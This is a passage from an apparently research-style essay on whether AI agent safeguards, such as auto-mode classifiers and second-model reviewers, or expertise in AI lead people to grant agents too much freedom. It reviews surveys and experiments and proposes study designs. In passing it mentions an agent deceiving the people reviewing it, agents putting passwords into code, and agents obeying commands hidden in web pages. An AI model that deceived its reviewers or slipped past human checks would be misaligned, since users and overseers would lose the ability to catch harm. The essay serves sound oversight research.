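The result could also be a side effect of sorting people by what they noticed. If stronger warnings lead the more suspicious participants to spot the problem, the people left in the group that noticed nothing will be more trusting on average, even if the warning changed nobody's trust. To avoid this, Li and colleagues would have to compare trust among everyone who saw each kind of warning.

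Even if the paradox were firmly established, it would be about how well experts check an agent's work, not how much freedom they give it. The researchers chose the tasks and what the agent could do. An IT professional who missed the deception might never have given such an agent access to their own mailbox.

### Developers who have heard about incidents

The survey by Wu and colleagues comes closer to linking knowledge with granting permissions carelessly. In August and September 2026, they asked 203 developers about the agents they already used. Nearly three-quarters knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice such as an agent putting passwords directly into code. Of these, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

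People who knew of incidents had 2.76 times the odds of approving agents' actions without close review (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78), even after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had joined the survey. So the difference isn't just because heavy users hear about more incidents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving more without close review, for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

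Awareness of incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Carelessness could lead to awareness, since developers who approve actions without checking them carefully may run into more bad practices in their own projects. The answers may also reflect how people fill in questionnaires, as someone who ticks many boxes in a list of incidents might also choose "often" more readily when asked about their habits. Wu and colleagues call these associations exploratory and do not claim causation. Still, the survey provides no evidence that hearing about incidents is enough to make people read requests carefully.

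Approving actions without close review can be sensible if the agent can do little damage, so we would expect developers who give agents more autonomy to use more safeguards, such as restricted access. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, with the use of various safeguards. None of the 110 comparisons was significant. In 48 of 77 other comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. So developers don't seem to have made up for greater autonomy with more safeguards or closer review.

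This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding excessive freedom, but it doesn't establish it. A sample of 203 people could miss a modest tendency to add safeguards. The developers also reported only which safeguards they used, not how well these worked. Someone who runs an agent in a well-isolated container may be safer than someone who reports four safeguards.

### Wider freedom and too much freedom

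Of the four kinds of expertise, time spent using agents has the clearest link to wider permissions. Agents also tend to do more work per instruction for people who are skilled in the task. None of these studies tests whether technical knowledge of AI, or confidence in one's own knowledge, leads people to give agents more freedom. The students in the experiment by Pochampally and colleagues knew chatbots well and were cautious about letting an agent send email, but the experiment had no comparison group that knew less about AI.

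None of the studies shows that people with any kind of expertise give agents more freedom than the risk warrants. Showing that would require knowing how often the agents cause harm and how much freedom the same people would give them if they knew the rate. Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas 99.9% of Claude Code turns lasted less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, since METR measured how long the work would take a person and Anthropic measured how long the agent ran. We also can't infer how much damage an agent might do during a long task from its ability to finish it.

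Most permissions may be fairly harmless in practice. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API, which other companies use to build on its models, are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a week would take about eight that can't be undone. An experienced user who reads those eight before approving them and auto-approves the rest has given the agent a lot of freedom without being reckless. A user who auto-approves all 1,000 may be reckless, but both would count as heavy users of auto-approve if they turned it on for most of their sessions.

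The link between hours of use and looser permissions also gives little support to the idea that knowing AI well makes people careless. Someone can use an agent for 750 sessions without learning why it might lose an instruction, while a researcher who studies that problem may have used one only ten times. If people loosen permissions out of habit, the researcher would be the more cautious of the two.

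## Experiments that could test the two claims

To show that people delegate recklessly, researchers have to compare how much freedom people give an agent with how much they would give it if they knew the true risk. No published study of AI agents seems to have done this. Researchers could come closer by varying what people hear about a safeguard, giving people different training, using the change in Claude Code's default mode, or asking people to choose permissions for described tasks.

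### What to measure

Researchers could measure how much scope people grant an agent, how long they spend reviewing, how many planted dangerous requests they catch, and how much harm to expect from what they miss. Any one of these measures could mislead on its own.

The number of permissions a person grants an agent is easy to count but is a poor measure of risk. An agent that can run any command in an empty container has more permissions than one that can only send email from a finance director's account, but the second could do far more damage. Researchers should therefore weight each permission by the worst loss it allows and check whether the task needed it.

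Time spent reviewing doesn't show how well people reviewed. In Yan's study, people who wrote their own rules spent 129 seconds on permissions, including writing the rules, while people who approved everything by hand spent 142 seconds. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the rule-writers let through far more overreach.

The share of planted requests that people catch means little without the share of safe requests they reject. Psychologists combine the two in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

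d′ = z(share of dangerous requests rejected) − z(share of safe requests rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who can't tell dangerous requests from safe ones has a d′ of zero. Suppose Ana rejects 60% of dangerous requests and 5% of safe ones, and Ben rejects 80% and 40%. Ben catches more dangerous requests, but Ana's d′ is 1.9 and Ben's is 1.1, so Ana is better at telling the two kinds apart. Fatigue should lower d′, because tired people stop reading. Feeling protected could lower it for the same reason, or could leave it unchanged and make people approve more requests of both kinds.

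Expected harm is closest to what matters, but it can rise when people sensibly accept more risk to get more useful work done, and fall when the agent improves. Real accidents are also too rare for most experiments to measure harm by counting them. If 385 people each let an agent take 100 unreviewed actions and one in 1,000 actions is harmful, researchers should expect about 38 harmful actions, and chance alone could move that number by a dozen either way. Researchers would do better to estimate harm from the permissions people grant and the planted requests they approve, and to record how much useful work gets done.

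### Separating belief from protection

In the most direct test of the first claim, people would supervise an agent in a test environment. The researchers would randomly decide whether a second model blocks dangerous actions and, separately, whether to tell participants that one does. Everyone should see the same number of approval requests, since a safeguard that removes requests would also reduce fatigue. Blocked actions should look like ordinary errors, or participants who weren't told about the second model would discover it.

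This produces four groups. The table shows what we would expect from each if people adjust sensibly to what they hear, if they compensate recklessly, or if fatigue is the only problem.

| What people hear, and what is true | Sensible adjustment | Reckless compensation | Fatigue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer, and there is none | Normal caution | Normal caution | Catches fall as requests add up |
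| No reviewer, but there is one | Same behaviour, less harm | Same behaviour, less harm | Same decline, less harm |
| A reviewer, but there is none | More freedom or less checking, and more harm | The same, often to a greater degree | Same decline as with no reviewer |
| A reviewer, and there is one | More freedom, which people keep after learning how often it fails | More freedom, some of which they withdraw after learning this | Same decline, less harm |

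The hidden reviewer lets researchers measure how much harm there would be if behaviour had not changed. They need that figure to calculate the offset, and road researchers usually have to estimate it.

If people who hear about a reviewer give the agent more freedom, that is risk compensation, but it may not be reckless. To test whether it is, researchers could tell them how often the reviewer fails and let them change the agent's permissions before another round of work. Some people may restrict the agent simply because someone asked them to reconsider, so a comparison group should get the same chance after hearing something irrelevant.

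Researchers could tell one group of participants something true but vague, such as "a second model checks each action", which is roughly what users of real products hear. Before giving the true figure, the researchers could ask participants how many of 100 dangerous actions the reviewer would stop, and pay a bonus for accurate answers. If someone says 95, learns that it is 80 and then withdraws permissions, they had been delegating recklessly. A group told about a reviewer that doesn't exist would be less informative, because withdrawing permissions after learning the truth would only show that the researchers had misled them.

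To measure fatigue, researchers should plant dangerous requests at random points in the session. They could then compare people who meet one early with people who meet one late, because random timing makes it unlikely that the late group was more careless from the start.

### Deception, stakes and changes of protection

The researchers tell two of the four groups something false. This is easier to justify if nothing in the test environment belongs to the participants and no dangerous action can run. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, for example, only the displayed command was fake. An ethics board should still review the plan beforehand. Afterwards, the researchers should promptly explain what was false and why, so that nobody goes home believing that their own agent has the reviewer they heard about. They should also let people withdraw their data and ask whether they had suspected anything.

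The researchers could also avoid lying by telling half the participants that they have a 90% chance of getting a reviewer and the other half that they have a 10% chance, then assigning reviewers at random with those odds. Each group would then include people with and without a reviewer. But only one in ten people told 90% would lack a reviewer, and the two groups' beliefs would differ by at most 80 percentage points instead of 100. If behaviour changes in proportion to belief, detecting the smaller effect would require over 50% more participants.

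Participants also need something to lose. Yan paid people $10 for about 11 minutes, whatever they approved. A researcher could add a $20 bonus and deduct $5 for each harmful action that gets through. Losing $5 is still far less serious than losing a company's database, but it would give people a reason to read what they approve. For some participants, the deduction could come out of another participant's bonus instead. If people know the true failure rate and give the agent more freedom when someone else pays, they are ignoring risks to others.

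The go-kart experiment suggests that gaining protection can affect people differently from having had it all along. Researchers could randomly choose who gains a reviewer halfway through, who loses one, and who keeps the same arrangement. People who never switch would show how much behaviour changes with practice. The study should last several weeks if possible, because people may need time to start relying on a new safeguard. People who have met one planted command may look out for another, so the researchers would have to plant few commands and compare people who have met the same number.

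### Randomising training

Researchers can't randomly assign expertise in AI, but they can randomise training. One group could learn how agents fail, including how they can lose instructions in long conversations and follow commands hidden in web pages. Another could practise reviewing an agent's requests and be told immediately which dangerous ones they missed. A comparison group could take an equally long course on something unrelated. The course shouldn't teach people how to get more out of agents, because that might make them overconfident, as skid training did for some drivers.

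The students recruited by Pochampally and colleagues would be good participants for this experiment. They were new to agents and had little habit of approving requests, so the training would have less to overcome.

Companies often give phishing training only to employees who have just clicked on a fake phishing email. An analyst who compares these employees with everyone else can't separate the effect of the training from existing differences between people who click and people who don't. Similarly, if people got a lesson only after approving a planted command, the most careless would receive the most training. Everyone in the practice group should therefore get feedback on a schedule fixed in advance, covering the commands they caught as well as those they missed.

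Researchers should test knowledge with factual questions and measure confidence separately, for instance by asking people how many of ten dangerous commands they would catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the course on failures raises knowledge by 20 points and confidence by 10, and practice raises knowledge by 10 but lowers confidence by 10. Compared with the comparison group, people who took the course approve 2 percentage points more risky permissions, and people who practised approve 8 points fewer. If training works only through knowledge and confidence, and their effects simply add up, these results imply that each point of knowledge lowers approvals by 0.2 points and each point of confidence raises them by 0.6:

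20 × (−0.2) + 10 × 0.6 = 2

10 × (−0.2) − 10 × 0.6 = −8

In this example, the course makes people less careful overall, even though the knowledge it teaches makes them more careful. A researcher who measured only approvals would wrongly blame the knowledge. The calculation assumes that the course affects approvals only through knowledge and confidence. That is doubtful, because practice may also teach people to recognise particular commands, which could lower approvals even if their knowledge and confidence stayed the same.

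An afternoon's course also can't reproduce ten years of working on AI, so this experiment could show whether learning about failures makes people more or less careful, but not whether a career in the field changes them in other ways. Researchers could get some evidence on that by running the same test on AI specialists and on programmers who use agents just as often. That comparison would not be randomised, so it would be weaker evidence.

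### The auto mode rollout as a natural experiment

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). It stayed opt-in for Enterprise customers and for people using Anthropic's API or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock. Researchers can learn something from this difference in timing, although nobody assigned customers to the groups at random.

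They could use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of sessions in which the agent can reach a live database rises from 10% to 16% for subscribers whose default changed, and from 14% to 17% for other customers. The estimated effect of the new default is

(16 − 10) − (17 − 14) = 3 percentage points

Subtracting the other customers' change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general growth in trust. The groups don't have to start out alike, but the method assumes they would have changed by equal amounts if the default had stayed the same.

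Researchers can partly check that assumption by testing whether the two groups' habits were changing in parallel before August. More and more users were already writing rules to allow shell commands. The approval rate Anthropic reported also rose four points between March and August, although Anthropic may have counted requests differently in the two months. If these trends were steeper among subscribers than among large companies, researchers using difference-in-differences would wrongly attribute the gap to the new default.

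Not everyone in the first group switched. According to Anthropic's documentation, people who had set a different default kept it, though some were asked once whether to change it. People running an older version of Claude Code also stayed in Manual mode. Anthropic's *Changelog* mentions a bug that started some fresh installations in Manual mode instead of auto mode. Some people in the comparison group may already have been using auto mode, because Anthropic had made it available as an option on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry in June (Anthropic, 2026).

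Researchers can adjust for this by dividing the effect by the difference in how much auto mode use grew. Suppose its share of sessions rises from 20% to 75% among subscribers and from 20% to 25% among the others, a difference of 50 points. A 3-point effect then becomes 3 ÷ 0.5, or 6 points, per switched session. That figure applies only to people who accept whatever default they get, and they may think less about permissions than people who choose their own. Teams whose administrators had fixed the default provide a check, because their mode didn't change and any apparent effect among them must have another cause.

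The comparison lasted only about six weeks before auto mode became the default for cloud providers on 25 September and for every plan and provider on 28 September (Anthropic, 2026). People might take longer than six weeks to start trusting an agent with more valuable work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also became the default Sonnet model on Anthropic's own API on 28 September, so it would be hard to tell whether any later change came from auto mode or the new model. Organisations with settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode. They could be used for a longer comparison, but hospitals and freelance programmers are poorly matched.

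Other changes affected the subscribers at about the same time:

- A week before the switch, Anthropic stopped charging them for the extra computation that the auto mode classifier uses, which gave them another reason to choose auto mode.
- In auto mode, Claude Code encourages the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The number of actions per prompt could therefore rise even if users felt no safer.
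- Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one allowing every Python command, but leaves them in the user's settings file. Researchers who counted rules in these files would be counting permissions that no longer applied.
- On 23 September, the classifier began checking more kinds of command in some sessions, so the safeguard itself changed during the comparison.

The best outcomes to measure would therefore be choices that only the user makes, such as which folders, accounts and passwords the agent gets. The researchers would need data on these choices for the same people before and after the switch, along with each session's date, plan, provider, software version and permission mode, and some measure of harm. Anthropic already builds measures of agent autonomy from Claude Code and its API, so it may have much of this data. Outsiders would find the data harder to get. Companies can export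 their own Claude Code usage records, but Anthropic didn't add labels for the plan and provider until 3 November, after both groups had switched.

Even complete records would cover only a handful of plans and providers that changed at different times. If something else happened to Enterprise customers in September, such as a freeze on software changes, researchers couldn't tell whether the freeze or the default caused the difference, even with millions of sessions. They also couldn't tell from the records what users believed about the classifier in July, or whether users delegated more because they felt safe or because the interruptions stopped.

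A company could avoid most of these problems by changing the default for a random half of its users a couple of months before the rest and asking both halves how well protected they feel. Companies will have more chances to do this. In October, for example, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps, again starting with the Pro, Max and Team plans and leaving Enterprise for later.

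### Choosing permissions for described tasks

In a choice experiment, people read short descriptions of tasks and decide what to let an agent do. Researchers could vary the safeguard, whether mistakes can be undone, how much damage a mistake would do, and who would bear the loss. Each person responds to many combinations, so researchers can see how much each feature matters without building a working agent for every case.

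*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful model for these experiments. The researchers recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by answering 20 questions about sharing data. People could answer "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never". In five questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task did not require, so the researchers could tell when people shared too much. People shared this unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they thought it was unnecessary.

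People who said they were more familiar with AI tended to share more. This seems to fit the second claim, but familiarity was self-reported, and those who shared more did not necessarily share too much. The researchers also asked people about privacy at the start and warned them with every question that the assistant might request too much data. People may share even more freely without those reminders.

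A choice experiment about safeguards could compare people's answers with a rational benchmark. Suppose the researchers fit this equation to the answers:

log odds of granting permission = b₀ + b₁ · safeguard − b₂ · log₂(possible loss) − b₃ · irreversible

If b₁ is 0.9 and b₂ is 0.3, adding the safeguard has the same effect as halving the possible loss three times, so people would accept a possible loss eight times as large because of it. If they know that the safeguard stops 80% of harmful actions, which reduces expected harm only fivefold, they are acting as if it stopped 87.5%.

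That result could have another explanation, because people often respond too little to large numbers. If they treat a $2,000 loss as barely worse than a $1,000 loss, b₂ will be small and the safeguard will seem to matter too much. The researchers could check by offering people two agents with the same expected harm. One makes 10 harmful attempts per 10,000 actions, and a reviewer stops eight of them. The other makes two and has no reviewer. If people give the agent with the reviewer more freedom, the presence of a safeguard is probably making them feel safer than they are.

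People may also choose differently on paper than at work. To address this, researchers could tell participants that one of their answers, picked at random, will be carried out with part of their payment at stake. They could also give some of the same participants a working agent afterwards and check whether their choices are similar.

### How many people these experiments need

For a comparison between two equal groups, a standard approximation is

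people per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who approve or catch something in each group. The 7.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

| What the researchers want to find out | People per group |
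|---|---|
| Whether approval of overreach rises from 40% to 50% | 385 |
| Whether catches of dangerous commands fall from 13.6% to 10% | About 1,255 |
| Whether training raises catches from 13.6% to 20% | About 530 |
| Whether any rise in approval from 40% is smaller than 5 points, if there is really no rise | About 1,505 |

The last row matters because a non-significant result doesn't show that a safeguard has no effect on behaviour. To claim that, researchers should decide in advance how large an effect they want to rule out. Yan set no such margin for how many of the required actions people completed, so rightly did not claim that the three permission systems were equivalent on that measure.

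By these figures, the existing studies look small for this purpose. If the vendor had told half of the 1,053 testers about a reviewer, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if telling them cut their catch rate from 13.6% to about 8% or lower. Confirming the six-point gap between Yan's automated review and manual approval groups would take about 1,140 decisions per group if each decision were independent. But each person made seven such decisions, and someone who approves one overreach action is more likely to approve another. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between a person's decisions, the study would need about 360 people per group, and Yan had 44 and 34.

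Planting three dangerous commands per person instead of one would reduce the number of people needed per group from 1,255 to about 670, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between the same person's responses. Because of that correlation, the number doesn't fall to a third. People may also grow suspicious after the first command.

Testing the two claims together requires the most people. To find out whether hearing about a safeguard raises approvals by 10 points more among people trained in AI than among others, researchers would need about 770 people in each of four groups, or 3,080 in total. If a study with 100 people per group found no such difference, that would be very weak evidence that none exists.

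### A planned programme on lowered guard

*The Mirage of Safety* (Abouzahra, 2026) describes planned experiments on a closely related idea. It suggests that people become less vigilant when an AI agent interprets things for them, which it calls the "AI Guard-Down Effect". For example, an agent sorting someone's messages might describe one as a routine invoice. The person would take that description as a sign of safety, think less for themselves, and neither check the message nor see it as a threat.

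Abouzahra plans to test this in three settings: sorting messages, sharing sensitive data, and using AI tools at work without the employer's approval. The proposal was presented at a 2026 information systems conference, and no results seem to have appeared by early December. The hypothesis is worth testing, but the proposal is not evidence for the first claim.

The proposed effect also differs from risk compensation in response to a sandbox or auto mode. Those safeguards are meant to catch the agent's mistakes, whereas here people see the agent's own judgement as the safeguard, so they could check less even with no other protection. A good experiment would therefore randomise both whether the agent reassures people and whether a separate reviewer exists. If reassurance reduced checking just as much when people knew there was no reviewer, better information about reviewers would not solve the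 problem.

As a remedy, Abouzahra suggests "Strategic Friction", which means deliberately making some actions take more effort. Any test of it should measure how often people reject safe actions as well as dangerous ones, because a delay that makes people reject more actions of both kinds could look like better judgement. The test should also run long enough to show whether people learn to click through the extra step, as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel.

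### Results that would count for or against each claim

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards make people delegate recklessly | People who hear a true but vague description of a reviewer grant more, then cut back when they learn how often it fails | They grant no more than others, or grant more and keep it after learning the failure rate |
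| Safeguards make people delegate recklessly | People check less from the first request if they believe in a reviewer | Checking declines equally with the number of requests, whatever people believe |
| Safeguards make people delegate recklessly | People give an agent with a reviewer more freedom than an equally safe agent without one | They give both agents the same freedom |
| Safeguards make people delegate recklessly | Knowing the true risk, people protected from their own losses delegate more and leave others to bear the harm | They hold back just as much when others would bear the harm |
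| Safeguards make people delegate recklessly | After a randomised switch to auto mode, people give agents riskier access and overestimate the classifier | A study large enough to detect a modest rise in risky access finds none |
| Knowing AI well makes people delegate recklessly | People who learn how agents fail grant more permissions that they later withdraw on hearing the true risk | They grant fewer such permissions than people without the training |
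| Knowing AI well makes people delegate recklessly | People who score higher on a factual test delegate more recklessly than others with equal confidence and hours of use | Confidence or hours of use predicts reckless delegation, and knowledge adds nothing or reduces it |
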